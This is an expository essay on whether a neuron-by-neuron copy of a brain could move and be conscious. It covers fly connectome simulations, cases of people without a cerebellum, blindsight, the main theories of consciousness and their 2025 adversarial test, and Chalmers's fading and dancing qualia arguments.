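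In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) showed that a realistic walk is little proof that a model reproduces an animal's nervous system. They connected the 302 neurons of a worm, which has no legs, to a fly's body. They sent signals from the fly's joints to the worm's sensory neurons at random. Then they used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to train an artificial network that turned the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements. The body walked like a real fly.

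Brunton and colleagues argue that a randomly connected network would have done just as well as the worm's, because all the learning happened in the trained network. The same problem arises when the connectome is part of the controller, as in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026). To find out what the real wiring adds, researchers have to compare it with scrambled wiring trained the same way.

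### One number from a whole nervous system

Researchers can also leave out the training. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, from October 2026, John Minnick and colleagues simulated the female's brain and nerve cord with Shiu's settings and connected them to a body through fixed rules. Twenty simulated flies, each with its own random input, searched nine arenas for 32 sources of odor. With the real wiring, they found 95 percent of the sources. When the researchers shuffled the wiring but kept the number and type of each neuron's connections, the flies found 18 percent.

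This looks like strong evidence that the wiring can navigate, but the steering rule did much of the work. In simplified form, the rule was

turn = valence × (odor on the left − odor on the right).

The valence is a single number that the program calculates from the output of the mushroom body, the fly's center for learning about odors. If the valence is positive, a rule outside the network turns the fly toward the stronger odor. Minnick and colleagues acknowledge that they did not show that the connectome computes the turn.

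A month later, Muñoz Arias rebuilt the experiment in *The cyborg fly* (2026) and fixed the valence at 1. The table shows the average number of sources found, out of 32.

| Network | Original | Rebuilt | Rebuilt, valence fixed at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real wiring | 30.3 | 22.8 | 23.5 |
| Shuffled wiring | 5.8 | 6.2 | 22.9 |
| Mushroom body disabled | 3.5 | 2.7 | 24.8 |
| None (random walk) | 2.2 | 1.9 | not applicable |

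Once the valence was fixed, the real wiring had no advantage. With the steering rule switched off, the fly did no better than a random walk, even though its network still produced the full valence. The rebuilt version is not an exact repeat, because its score didn't match the original and Muñoz Arias had to fill gaps in the published description. But the original study found much the same thing in a smaller test, where setting the valence by hand restored most or all of the lost navigation.

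### What the wiring does without help

Muñoz Arias also ran the male and female connectomes in simulated bodies without a trained controller. Sugar on the mouthparts made both simulated flies extend the proboscis in every run. Pushing a leg joint made the motor neurons that resist the push more active. This reflex appeared in 39 of 40 tests with different simulated muscles and motors, so it seems to depend more on the wiring than on the details of the body.

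But neither fly could hold itself up or coordinate six legs. With all six on the ground, the body tipped over. The circuits for individual legs did produce a stepping rhythm when the model used smoothly varying firing rates, but almost never when it used spikes. In the air, the flies tipped past 45 degrees within a quarter of a second. Once a trained controller kept them upright, neurons in the connectome could steer the flight.

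The shuffling tests indicate roughly how exact a copy has to be. The feeding response survived when Muñoz Arias shuffled connections among neurons of the same type, but disappeared when the shuffling mixed types. The leg reflex changed in most tests even when the shuffling stayed within a type. Some functions may therefore need only the right pattern of connections between cell types, which would be much easier to measure in a human brain than every synapse.

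Other failures occur because the maps lack information. A fly escapes a threat when a large neuron called the giant fiber activates its jumping muscles. Minnick and colleagues found only 13 chemical synapses between the giant fiber and the main jump motor neurons, too few to make the motor neurons fire. In a real fly, gap junctions also carry the signal, and the pathway worked when the researchers added a substitute connection.

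Steering failed for a different reason. One of the neurons that turn a walking fly reduces the activity that drives the legs on its own side. Shiu's model has no activity without input, so the neuron had nothing to reduce, and stimulating it turned the simulated fly the wrong way. To reproduce such behavior correctly, a modeler would need to know what the nervous system is doing before the stimulus arrives.

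The fly walks and flies with about 160,000 neurons, which weakens the idea that coordinated movement takes billions. But a model with 160,000 neurons and the measured wiring still can't walk, so matching the number of neurons and their connections isn't enough to make a working copy.

### What a copy of human movement would require

To copy the human system for reaching, researchers would need a connectome of the cortex, cerebellum, brainstem and spinal cord, along with the nerves that connect them to the arm. They would also need to measure synapse strengths, gap junctions and the effects of neuromodulators, and to record neural activity while a person moved. They would need a realistic arm as well, because muscles also affect movement. In the fly, changing the simulated muscles varied the walking speed between about 5 and 14 millimeters per second with the same connectome.

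A mouse would be a more realistic first target, but cost estimates vary enormously. An Asimov Press essay cites a 2023 report by the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, that estimated $200 million to $300 million for imaging, another $7 billion to $21 billion for proofreading, and up to 17 years for the whole project. The essay's own estimate is that about five years and $100 million would now be enough.

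The new estimate relies on three advances. Researchers can swell brain tissue to 20 times its normal size, so they can trace neurons with light microscopes instead of electron microscopes. They can also give neurons distinct colors, so the software confuses them less often. With Google's PATHFINDER software, proofreading covers about 67,200 cubic micrometers an hour. Proofreading a mouse brain of about 500 cubic millimeters would take 7.4 million hours at that rate. To finish in five years, about 170 such processes would have to run day and night.

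That is feasible, but nobody has used these tools on a whole mammal's brain. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, current projects aim for 10 cubic millimeters, or 2 to 3 percent of a mouse brain. The $100 million figure is better read as a target than as a price.

A human brain would produce 2,000 to 2,800 times as much image data as a mouse brain. If costs rose in proportion, even the low estimate for mapping a mouse brain would become $200 billion to $280 billion for a human one. The images would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, although the best compression methods might reduce that by a factor of up to 128. AI has driven much of the recent fall in mapping costs, so they could keep dropping quickly.

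Recording activity is harder to speed up because the brain has to be alive, whereas researchers can take as long as they need to image preserved tissue. Nobody has recorded at least 90 percent of an animal's neurons at once, even in the worm. The best coverage is about 80 percent of the brain in young zebrafish, which are transparent. Light scatters in a mouse's brain, so microscopes can follow only about a million neurons near the surface, usually too slowly to detect single spikes. Electrodes are fast enough but reach only a few thousand cells.

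If an electrode could pick up every neuron within a cube 0.2 millimeters on a side, covering a human brain of 1.2 million cubic millimeters would take 150 million electrodes. In the cerebellum, each cube would contain about 3,600 neurons, far more than software can separate today. Inserting so many electrodes would also probably impair the movements they were meant to record.

Zanichelli and colleagues therefore propose using findings from small animals to infer what unrecorded human neurons do. In May 2026 the Allen Institute estimated that emulations of a fly and a zebrafish were three to eight years away, and that a human emulation was probably a few decades away. It also expects that researchers will have to infer the function of some human neurons. They could check those inferences only in the few parts of the brain where doctors already record from patients, so mistakes elsewhere might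 go unnoticed.

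## Whether consciousness depends on the number of neurons

Anyone who argues that a machine with ten billion coordinated neurons would be conscious assumes that consciousness comes from large numbers of neurons working together. The cerebellum is a good test of that assumption because it holds about 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons, yet people born without one are conscious.

### People born without a cerebellum

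*A new case of complete primary cerebellar agenesis* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2014) describes a 24-year-old woman who went to hospital with dizziness, nausea and vomiting. Scans showed no cerebellar tissue. She had first stood without help at 4 and walked at 7, and her speech was unintelligible until she was 6. She never ran or jumped, and she did not go to school. As an adult she walked unsteadily and had a mild mental impairment. She was married and had a daughter.

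*Absence of associative motor learning and impaired time perception* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2018) describes a 26-year-old woman without a cerebellum, probably the same person. The researchers tried to condition her to blink, using training in which a signal such as a tone comes just before a puff of air to the eye. Most people soon learn to blink before the puff arrives, but she had not learned to after a week. When she tried to reproduce time intervals, she also made those under a second too long and longer ones too short.

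In an older case, a man known as H.C. died in London in 1939, aged 76, with only a small remnant of a cerebellum. His brain went to a teaching collection in Cambridge, where lecturers came to believe that he had moved normally. In 1994 Mitchell Glickstein called this a myth and wrote that there was no evidence of how H.C. had moved. *Cerebellar agenesis revisited* (Boyd, 2010) responded with evidence from a rediscovered folder of notes. H.C.'s death certificate listed his occupation as manual laborer. Hospital notes from his last nine years mention slurred speech and an unsteady walk, but also a fair memory of his own life. H.C. could therefore hold a job, but nobody recorded how well he moved while he had it.

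*Life without a cerebellum* (Lemon and Edgley, 2010) compares him with H.K., a 59-year-old woman whose doctors scanned her for sudden hearing loss and found that her cerebellum was almost entirely missing. She was clumsy with her hands and had never learned to read or write, but she worked in an electronics workshop. *Two Curious Cases of Complete Cerebellar Agenesis* (Leck and Pickett, 2021) describes two people who had done more demanding work, an accountant of 55 and a retired mechanic of 70. Both had had poor balance since childhood, but neither had a brain scan until they saw doctors about other problems late in life.

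None of these papers tested whether the patients were conscious, because nobody doubted it. The patients complained of dizziness, back pain and headaches, which is the same kind of evidence we have for anybody else's experience. A medical student made this argument in a forum post, *Correcting a misconception*, and one commenter objected that a normal life doesn't show whether a missing cerebellum changes how intense a person's experience is. That is true, but the argument only requires that a person can be conscious without these neurons, which the cases show.

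If the rest of her brain was typical, the woman Yu and colleagues described still had about 17 billion neurons, a fifth of the usual number. People can lose many neurons from the cortex too. Fiez and Stoodley (2024) note in *Small but Mighty* that people can keep remarkably good language after surgeons remove the left hemisphere of the cerebrum early in life. That would leave them with about 8 billion neurons in the cortex, plus those in the cerebellum.

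### What the cerebellum contributes

Fiez and Stoodley discuss these patients to correct a "neuromyth", the belief that people without a cerebellum are unimpaired. They write that in every well-studied case, the person had problems with thinking or language as well as movement. They suggest that the cerebellum makes thought faster and more accurate by predicting what will come next, much as it does for movement.

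Evidence from adults with damage to the cerebellum suggests the same. Tenório, Vieira and colleagues (2026), in *The cognitive cerebellum*, trace the idea to a study of 20 patients with damage only to the cerebellum. Many had trouble with planning, abstract reasoning and working memory, and some became emotionally flat or behaved inappropriately. Imaging also shows activity in the cerebellum during mental tasks that involve no movement. *The basal ganglia and the cerebellum in human emotion* reports that some patients also laugh or cry uncontrollably.

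The size of these effects is unclear. *A journey through the anatomy of the cerebellum* describes the cognitive signs of cerebellar damage as usually subtle. Lemon and Edgley point out that a person who must constantly attend to balance and posture has less attention left for a test. People born without a cerebellum often have other abnormalities. *Cerebellar Agenesis and Bilateral Polimicrogyria* (Costanzo, Zanni and colleagues, 2022) describes a girl, followed for ten years, whose thinking and behavior got worse in adolescence, but she also had a malformed cortex and epilepsy.

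A few studies link the cerebellum to consciousness more directly. *Widespread, perception-related information in the human brain scales with levels of consciousness* reports that the amount of information the cerebellum carries about a stimulus changes with sedation, though less simply than in the cortex. *Cerebellar Purkinje cell firing promotes conscious recovery from anesthesia state* reports that animals recovered from anesthesia sooner when researchers used light to activate their Purkinje cells, and later when researchers inhibited the cells. But something can help wake people without being part of what they experience, as an alarm clock does. The cerebellum probably affects what people think and feel, and perhaps how quickly they wake, but they can be conscious without it.

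### Movement without awareness

Someone who lifts a cup is aware of the cup, and perhaps of the arm, but not of which muscle fibers contract or when. *Identifying Consciousness in Other Creatures* notes that researchers generally consider this part of movement unconscious. Much of the coordination that makes a simple movement seem impressive is therefore unconscious.

*Simultaneous bidirectional hindlimb locomotion in decerebrate cats* (Lyakhovetskii, Merkulyeva and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment on cats whose cerebrum, which includes the cortex, had been disconnected from the rest of the nervous system. The cats were put on a treadmill with two belts running in opposite directions. When their spinal cord was stimulated with electricity, they stepped forward with one hind leg and backward with the other. The brainstem and spinal cord were enough to produce this gait.

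The evidence in people is thinner. Minassian, Bayart and colleagues (2023), in *Rare phenomena of central rhythm and pattern generation*, applied similar stimulation to a man whose spinal cord injury had cut his legs off from his brain. The activity in his leg muscles alternated between left and right and between bending and straightening, as in walking, but he was not walking. *Spinal Locomotion in Cats Following Spinal Cord Injury* states that even a cat needs signals from the brain to walk. According to *Operation regimes of spinal circuits controlling locomotion*, the spinal cord produces the basic rhythm while the brain starts, stops and steers the movement.

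Some researchers doubt that the spinal cord has a dedicated rhythm generator. *Biological data questions the support of the self inhibition* cites purely mechanical walkers, which have no controller but step much like animals when an outside force moves them. If a treadmill and the shape of the legs produce much of the stepping motion, walking requires even less from the nervous system.

The cats are weaker evidence about awareness than about movement, because they can't report what they feel and some scientists think the brainstem can support a basic form of consciousness without a cortex. Patients with damaged vision are a better test because they can describe what they see.

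A patient known as D.F. lost the ability to recognize shapes after carbon monoxide poisoning. *How do the two visual streams interact with each other?* recounts how researchers set a slot at random angles and asked her to describe its tilt. Her answers bore little or no relation to the real angle. But when she pushed a card through the slot, her hand began to turn the right way as soon as it moved. She also failed when asked to hold her arm still and tilt the card to match the slot, so her difficulty was not just with putting the angle into words.

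Whitwell, Milner and Goodale (2014), in *The Two Visual Systems Hypothesis*, explain this with two pathways from the visual cortex. One, which D.F.'s poisoning damaged, produces what we consciously see, and the other guides the hands. *The “What” and “How” of Pantomime Actions* notes that some patients have the opposite problem, called optic ataxia, in which they describe objects fluently but have great difficulty reaching for them.

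Such a neat contrast may not hold for D.F. *Grasping and Pointing in Visual Periphery* (Hesse and Schenk, 2013) found that she reached and grasped less well when the target was away from the center of her gaze. *Pointing in Visual Periphery* (Hesse, Ball and Schenk, 2014) adds that scans show thinning in her pathway for action too. This weakens the claim that only one of her pathways is damaged. It matters less here, because she could still turn her hand to match a tilt that she could not report.

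Blindsight is a more extreme case. People with this condition have damage to the primary visual cortex and say they have no visual experience in part of their field of view. When researchers asked one patient, D.B., to guess where a light had flashed, he pointed to it accurately, according to *Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account*. *Unconscious knowledge* reports that such patients can sometimes grasp objects and steer around obstacles that they say they cannot see.

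Skeptics reply that these patients do see something, but so faintly that they don't report it. A simple model shows how someone could guess well and still seem blind. Suppose the evidence for a light is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and its average is 1 when there is a light and 0 when there isn't. A person who must say which of two moments had the light, and always picks the one with stronger evidence, will be right with probability Φ(1/√2), or about 76 percent, where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. If the same person says "I saw it" only when the evidence exceeds 3, they will report a light that is there with probability 1 − Φ(3 − 1), or only about 2 percent.

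Studies that ask patients in more detail about what they see support the skeptics. In *Seeing without Seeing?*, Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008) replicated the usual signs of blindsight in a patient, G.R., then ran a further experiment that suggested she had severely degraded conscious vision. *Reappraising intuitions about consciousness* reports that blindsight seems to disappear when patients can choose from four levels of clarity instead of "seen" or "not seen", though the paper does not rule out unconscious vision.

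Faint vision doesn't explain all the evidence, however. In the model, the person is equally sensitive to the light in both kinds of test but more cautious in one. *From Cortical Blindness to Conscious Visual Perception* cites evidence that in blindsight, sensitivity differs abnormally between the two tests, and that patients respond better to certain stimuli on the blind side than on the normal one. Some patients probably see faintly, while others do not see at all. Even if the skeptics are right, a person needs very little awareness to reach fairly accurately.

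### Elephants and bees

In 2014 Herculano-Houzel and colleagues estimated that an African elephant's brain had 257 billion neurons, three times the human average. If the total number of neurons determined how conscious an animal is, elephants would be far more conscious than people. Almost 98 percent of the elephant's neurons were in the cerebellum, perhaps because the trunk is hard to control. Its cortex had 5.6 billion, about a third as many as ours.

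Humans don't have the most neurons in the cortex either. Another study from 2014 estimated that the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its cortex, more than twice the human number. Pilot whales may have rich inner lives, but nobody has shown that they are more conscious than we are.

A honeybee has slightly under a million neurons. In 2016 Andrew Barron and Colin Klein argued that insects may have a basic form of experience, because their brains combine information about the body and its surroundings into a single model that guides behavior. The vertebrate midbrain does something similar, which Barron and Klein think is enough for experience. Critics replied that a brain could use such a model without feeling anything. In experiments published in 2022, bumblebees repeatedly rolled small balls without a reward, which the researchers compared to play. Since 2024, several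 hundred researchers have signed the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness, which describes consciousness in insects as a realistic possibility.

Consciousness in bees is a realistic possibility but hasn't been established, so we can't conclude from bees that a million neurons are enough. Macaques are better evidence that consciousness doesn't require ten billion. Their whole brains have fewer neurons than that, and hardly anyone doubts that they can feel pain.

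Even if consciousness doesn't require a particular number of neurons, the number might still affect how much an animal can experience. A brain with more neurons can tell apart more faces, smells and places, so its experience could be richer.

### What the leading theories focus on instead

Three of the leading theories of consciousness concern how neurons are organized, and none of them sets a minimum number.

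According to global workspace theory, many parts of the brain process information separately and without awareness. A piece of information becomes conscious when a widespread network makes it available to all of them, so that the person can report it, remember it or act on it. Supporters expect this to begin with a sudden surge of activity, called ignition, especially in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain.

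According to recurrent processing theory, consciousness depends on feedback between brain areas. When a picture appears, signals first travel from the early visual areas to later ones, which supporters of the theory believe happens without awareness. They believe the person consciously sees the picture only when the later areas send signals back and the two sets of areas keep influencing each other.

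If consciousness depends on feedback, that might explain why the cerebellum matters so little for it. *Specific mechanisms linking network information processing to the generation of qualia* proposes a related theory and argues that the feedback inside the cerebellum is only inhibitory, so its circuits can't sustain activity after an input ends. This claim is probably too strong, because in 2016 researchers found an excitatory pathway in mice from the cerebellum's output cells back to its surface. But the cerebellum seems to have much less excitatory feedback than the cortex, where neighboring neurons excite one another extensively.

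Integrated information theory is the most mathematical of the three. It identifies consciousness with a system's power to influence itself as a whole, beyond what its parts do separately, and measures this power with a quantity called phi. The current definition of phi is complicated, but two switches can illustrate a simplified version. Each switch is equally likely to be on or off, and each copies the other's state at every step. The pair's state fully determines its next state, which amounts to 2 bits of information. But neither switch's state gives any information about its own next state, so separating the switches loses both bits. If each switch instead keeps its own state, separating them loses nothing, and the pair has no integrated information.

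A billion pairs of the first kind, with no connections between one pair and another, would have no integrated information beyond that of the separate pairs, because dividing the collection between pairs loses nothing. Supporters of the theory make a similar argument about the cerebellum, whose many small circuits work largely independently. They also deny that an ordinary computer would be conscious just because it simulated a brain, since phi depends on the machine's physical structure.

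### The 2025 test of two theories

Nature published the largest direct test of two of these theories, *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025). Leading supporters of each theory, including Stanislas Dehaene for the workspace and Giulio Tononi for integrated information, agreed beforehand on what their theory predicted and what would count as a failure. Researchers who favored neither theory collected and analyzed the data.

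The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, which appeared for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds and faced left, right or forward. They watched for particular targets, and only some of the other pictures were relevant to that task. The researchers measured blood oxygen in 120 people and the brain's magnetic fields in 102. The other 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains.

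| What the researchers examined | Global workspace prediction | Integrated information prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the brain holds information about the picture | The prefrontal cortex holds it | The back of the cortex holds it, and the prefrontal cortex adds nothing | Both areas held the category, such as face or object. Only the back clearly held the direction a face was pointing |
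| How activity changes while the picture is visible | A surge when the picture appears and another when it disappears | Activity at the back for as long as the picture is visible | Some activity at the back lasted. The prefrontal cortex responded when the picture appeared but not when it disappeared |
| Which areas synchronize | The prefrontal cortex with areas that recognize the picture, briefly | Early and later visual areas, throughout | The measure chosen in advance supported neither. Another measure found brief links of both kinds |

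The missing second surge was the most serious problem for the workspace theory. A person's experience changes when a picture vanishes, so the workspace should update, producing a second surge of activity. In the main analysis, none of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted pair of surges. Many of them did respond when the picture appeared, so insensitive equipment is unlikely to explain the result.

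The results supported integrated information theory's prediction about duration, but only 25 of the 657 electrodes at the back of the cortex stayed active for as long as the picture was visible. Information about which way a face was pointing faded after half a second, even though the person could still see the face. The lack of lasting synchronization was a bigger problem for the theory, although this could be because only 12 electrodes were in the earliest visual areas.

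Ferrante and colleagues declined to name a winner. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* concludes that neither theory's central prediction was fully confirmed. But both theories could be revised, because the experiment tested their claims about where in the brain each process happens, not their underlying ideas. A supporter of the workspace theory could argue that the workspace lies outside the prefrontal cortex and keep the rest of the theory. The participants also saw every picture clearly, so the experiment couldn't compare conscious with unconscious vision.

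The data from people also lack recordings of single neurons. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan to test the same two theories in non-human primates and mice. Supporters of both theories, again including Tononi, helped write the plan, even though a mouse's brain has less than a thousandth as many neurons as ours.

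## The argument that a neuron-by-neuron copy would be conscious

If consciousness depends on how neurons are organized rather than how many there are, a machine with the same organization might be conscious. The best-known argument for this is a thought experiment in which somebody replaces a person's neurons with electronic devices, one at a time, while the person keeps talking and acting as before.

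### The case for functionalism

Functionalism dominated the philosophy of mind in the second half of the 20th century (Butlin, 2026, *Consciousness and AI*). One reason was multiple realizability, the idea that physically different systems can have the same mental state. Pain is a common example (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Multiple Realizability*). An octopus has a very different nervous system from ours, so if octopuses and people can both be in pain, pain can't simply be one kind of activity in human neurons. They would instead share the role that pain plays.

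Critics reply that the standard for comparing pains in this argument is looser than the standard for comparing brains. Human and octopus brains may have a lot in common at a coarse enough level. They differ in finer detail, but an octopus's pain probably differs from ours too.

Opponents of functionalism also describe systems that seem to have the right organization but no experience. Ned Block imagined the people of China exchanging signals as neurons do, and John Searle imagined a brain's organization in a set of water pipes. It seems absurd for either to feel anything. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, replies that it seems just as absurd for a mass of 100 billion neurons to feel anything, yet it does. Each side can appeal to intuition, so the debate tends to end in a stand-off. Chalmers offers the replacement argument to break it.

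### What "the same organization" means

To describe a system's functional organization, one lists its components, the states each can be in, and the rules by which those states change. For n components, the rules have the form

s<sub>i</sub>(t + 1) = f<sub>i</sub>(s<sub>1</sub>(t), …, s<sub>n</sub>(t), u(t)),

where s<sub>i</sub> is the state of component i, u is the input from outside, and f<sub>i</sub> is the rule for that component. A similar rule gives the system's outputs. Nothing in the description mentions what the components are made of. Two switches that copy each other's state at every step have the same organization as two people who copy each other's raised or lowered flags.

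A brain can be described this way at many levels. At a very coarse level it has two components, the left and right hemispheres, but many mindless systems also have two interacting parts. Chalmers therefore requires a level fine enough to determine everything the system is disposed to do, and thinks the level of individual neurons is probably fine enough. The two systems must also be in corresponding states, since someone who is awake doesn't share the experiences of a sleeping twin.

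### Replacing the neurons

The argument starts from the view that Chalmers wants to refute:

1. Suppose that a machine made of silicon chips could have the same fine-grained organization as a conscious person's brain and yet experience nothing.
2. Replace one of the person's neurons with a chip that gives the same outputs for the same inputs. Converters on the chip translate between its digital signals and the electrical and chemical signals of the surrounding cells.
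3. Replace a neighboring neuron in the same way and let the two chips communicate digitally. Continue until no neurons are left. The organization never changes, so neither does the person's behavior, including what the person says about experience.
4. The person had rich experience at the start and, by assumption, has none at the end. So either experience disappeared suddenly at one of the replacements, or it faded along the way.
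5. Both are very implausible. The assumption is therefore probably false, and the machine is conscious.

The argument depends on what the cases in which only some neurons have been replaced would have to be like. People often give a weaker version. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026), which rejects the conclusion, presents the argument as a simple induction: replacing one neuron makes a negligible difference, so replacing all of them, one by one, makes no difference either. This induction fails because small changes can add up, as Chalmers accepts. If each replacement removed one part in 86 billion of a person's experience, nobody could detect any single loss, but no experience would be left at the end.

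### Sudden disappearance and fading

If experience disappeared suddenly, replacing a single neuron would take a person from vivid experience to none. Swapping that neuron and its chip back and forth would turn the experience on and off. Chalmers objects that any particular cutoff would be arbitrary, and that no known fundamental law of nature has such a jump.

Sebastián and Martínez tried to make the jump less strange in 2024. They imagine that the vividness of experience, H, obeys the equation

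dH/dt = LH + H³ − H⁵,

where L depends on the number of active neurons. Setting the right-hand side to zero gives the levels at which H can settle. One is zero, and the stable level above zero is given by H² = [1 + √(1 + 4L)]/2. When L is 0, H can settle at 1. As L falls to −0.25, that level drops only to about 0.71. Just below −0.25 the square root has no real value, so the only level left is zero and experience collapses. The loss of one neuron could therefore end a fairly vivid experience.

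Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, is unconvinced, despite also wanting to defeat Chalmers's argument. Nobody has given a reason to think that vividness follows such an equation. Even if it did, H would pass through every value between 0.71 and zero as it fell, so there would be a period of faded experience.

The other possibility is that experience fades as the chips take over. Chalmers imagines Joe, who is halfway through the process and watching a basketball game. Because his functional organization is the same as before, Joe says that the players' uniforms are bright red and yellow and that the crowd is deafening, but he experiences a tepid pink and a distant rumble. He believes what he says, at least if belief is a matter of how the brain processes information. Joe would then be a rational, attentive, conscious person who is wrong about almost everything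 he is experiencing. Chalmers considers this much less plausible than the possibility that Joe's experience hasn't changed.

When somebody falls asleep, their experience fades, but they also react more slowly and don't usually claim to be wide awake, so the way their brain works has changed too. Joe's brain works as it did before, and only the material has changed.

### Dancing qualia

The fading case concerns whether the machine has any experience, but not whether its experience is the same as the person's. The machine might see blue where the person saw red. Chalmers uses a second thought experiment about qualia, the felt qualities of experience, to rule this out.

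Suppose that the full replacement would turn a person's experience of red into one of blue, and that it happens in ten stages, each replacing a tenth of the brain. If the difference between the two experiences is D, at least one stage must change the experience by D/10 or more. Red and blue are so different that the person should notice a change of that size.

Chalmers then imagines building the chips for that stage and installing them as a backup beside the original neurons, with a switch that puts one circuit or the other in control. Flipping the switch changes the person's experience of an apple from red to something noticeably different. Flipping it repeatedly makes the color "dance". But both circuits do the same thing, so the person doesn't pause, look surprised or form the thought that the apple has changed color, even while staring at it. He finds this even harder to accept than Joe's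 case.

Chalmers adds that if such changes were possible, they might be happening to everyone. The molecules in a brain change all the time while its cells keep doing the same jobs. If the material itself affects experience, our experience of color could be changing now without our noticing. A defender of biology could reply that replacing one protein molecule with another leaves living tissue in place, whereas replacing a neuron with a chip does not. That distinction is fairly natural, but it doesn't explain why living tissue should matter to experience.

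Chalmers concedes that the argument has some gaps. A very small change, such as from dark red to a slightly darker red, could go unnoticed at every stage. Replacing half the brain at once would be a poor test, because the switch might create a new person with no earlier experience to compare. Van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima object in *Let's Dance! The Equivocation in Chalmers' Dancing Qualia Argument* that the reasoning uses a term in two senses. The word "notice", at least, is ambiguous. If noticing is a kind of information processing, then it is trivially true that the person notices nothing, and the open question is how strange that would be. According to Mogensen, Chalmers originally thought the dancing case was stronger than the fading case but now thinks the reverse.

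### The conclusion, stated exactly

Chalmers concludes that, under the laws of nature, any system with the same fine-grained functional organization as a conscious system has qualitatively identical experiences.

Chalmers claims only that the principle holds as a matter of natural law. We can imagine a perfect functional copy of a person that feels nothing, just as we can imagine a world without gravity, but if the principle is true, no such copy can exist in our world. The principle is compatible with the view that experience is physical and with the view that it is something further that reliably accompanies certain physical systems. Chalmers presents the thought experiments as reasons to find the principle plausible, not as proof.

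The principle is also conditional. It covers any machine that has a brain's fine-grained organization, but doesn't imply that anyone can build one.

### Whether a chip could do a neuron's job

The second step of the argument assumes that a chip can have the same inputs and outputs as a neuron. Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, argues that making such a chip is far harder than the thought experiment suggests, because neurons do much more than receive and send spikes.

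Nitric oxide is a gas that carries signals between cells without needing a synapse. It passes through cell membranes and acts on structures inside, so a chip that monitored only a neuron's synapses would miss it. Neurons also respond to substances from glia and the blood. Timing matters too, because the length of a neuron's branches affects when its signals arrive.

A signal might change the inside of a neuron without making it fire, then affect how the neuron responds an hour later. Cao suggests counting these internal changes as part of the neuron's output, since they determine its later behavior. Engineers could try to calculate them all on a chip, but simulating the interaction of just two proteins for less than a millisecond takes an enormous amount of computing.

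In *AI and Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel (2026) accepts this objection and concludes that probably only another biological neuron could match a neuron in every relevant respect. If so, nobody could carry out even the first replacement.

This objection doesn't affect Chalmers's principle, as Cao explicitly says. The principle concerns systems with the same organization, and Cao doubts only that a very different material could have that organization. Chalmers likewise says that if silicon can't do what neurons do, the principle doesn't apply to silicon. The objection is much more damaging to the copy argument, which needs a machine that engineers can build.

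The objection is strongest if the chip has to match the neuron exactly. But people remain conscious while their cells age, die and change their chemistry, so a chip that stayed within a neuron's normal variation might be close enough. Defenders of the copy argument would then need another premise, that nearly the same organization gives nearly the same experience. This is plausible, but Chalmers's principle doesn't include it.

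The intermediate stages may also be harder to build than the finished machine. A chip next to living neurons must absorb and release real chemicals. Once all the neurons have been replaced, the chips can send each other digital messages instead of releasing nitric oxide, provided they still reproduce the gas's effects. So gradual replacement could be impossible even if the final copy is possible. Chalmers thinks a merely technical obstacle of this kind would not affect the principle.

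Consciousness probably doesn't require every detail of human neurons. Schwitzgebel points out that the observable universe has about a trillion galaxies, and that it would be odd if only Earth had conscious beings. Beings that evolved elsewhere are unlikely to share our ion channels and neurotransmitters. This is a reason to expect consciousness in more than one kind of material, though not in silicon specifically, since life everywhere might share some feature that chips lack.

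### Whether experience could fade unnoticed

Searle accepted that experience might fade but denied that the person would fail to notice. In his version, the patient realizes in horror that everything is going dark, tries to cry out, and hears a voice calmly report a red object. Chalmers answers that the horror has nowhere to occur, because the remaining neurons are doing exactly what they did when the person was enjoying the game, and the chips are doing what the missing neurons would have done. The patient would have to form a new belief without any change in how the brain processes information.

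A better objection is that people can be badly wrong about their own experience. Patients with Anton syndrome are blind because of brain damage but insist that they can see. Chalmers replies that these patients have impaired reasoning, whereas Joe reasons perfectly well. But Block responds, according to Mogensen, that Joe is impaired too, because he can no longer tell by introspection what he is experiencing. Joe counts as healthy only if health depends entirely on functional organization, which is close to what Chalmers is trying to prove.

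Schwitzgebel goes further and argues that Joe's reports are not evidence that he has any experience. The chips guarantee that he will describe his experience in the same way whatever happens to it, even if he has none. Brain replacement is also the sort of situation in which we should expect introspection to fail.

*Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) imagines replacing the neurons of a supporter of integrated information theory with software. The theory's supporters expect consciousness to fade during the replacement, but the resulting program would still insist that it was conscious while defending a theory that implies it isn't. This would embarrass the theory's supporters but wouldn't refute them, since they also expect the program to talk this way. Chalmers admits that performing the experiment would be pointless because everybody knows what the subject would say.

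Mogensen tries to avoid both sudden disappearance and fading. Suppose sculptors replace a bronze statue of Aristotle with gold, one tiny piece at a time. At some stage it becomes unclear whether the statue is still a bronze, but it never becomes a bronze of somebody else or a fainter bronze of Aristotle. Similarly, if consciousness is a pattern of brain activity, it may at some stage become unclear whether a mixture of neurons and chips is still a brain. It would then be indeterminate whether Joe has his original vivid experience, and he would have no other. So Joe would never be definitely conscious while mistaking pink for red.

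This reply works only if experience depends on the brain as a whole. Otherwise, surgeons could replace just the neurons for vision, and Joe would definitely be conscious, definitely lack visual experience, and be unable to notice the loss. Mogensen therefore assumes that each part of an experience is conscious only because it belongs to the whole. Many philosophers reject this assumption, but Chalmers accepts it with some caveats, so the reply is hard for him to dismiss.

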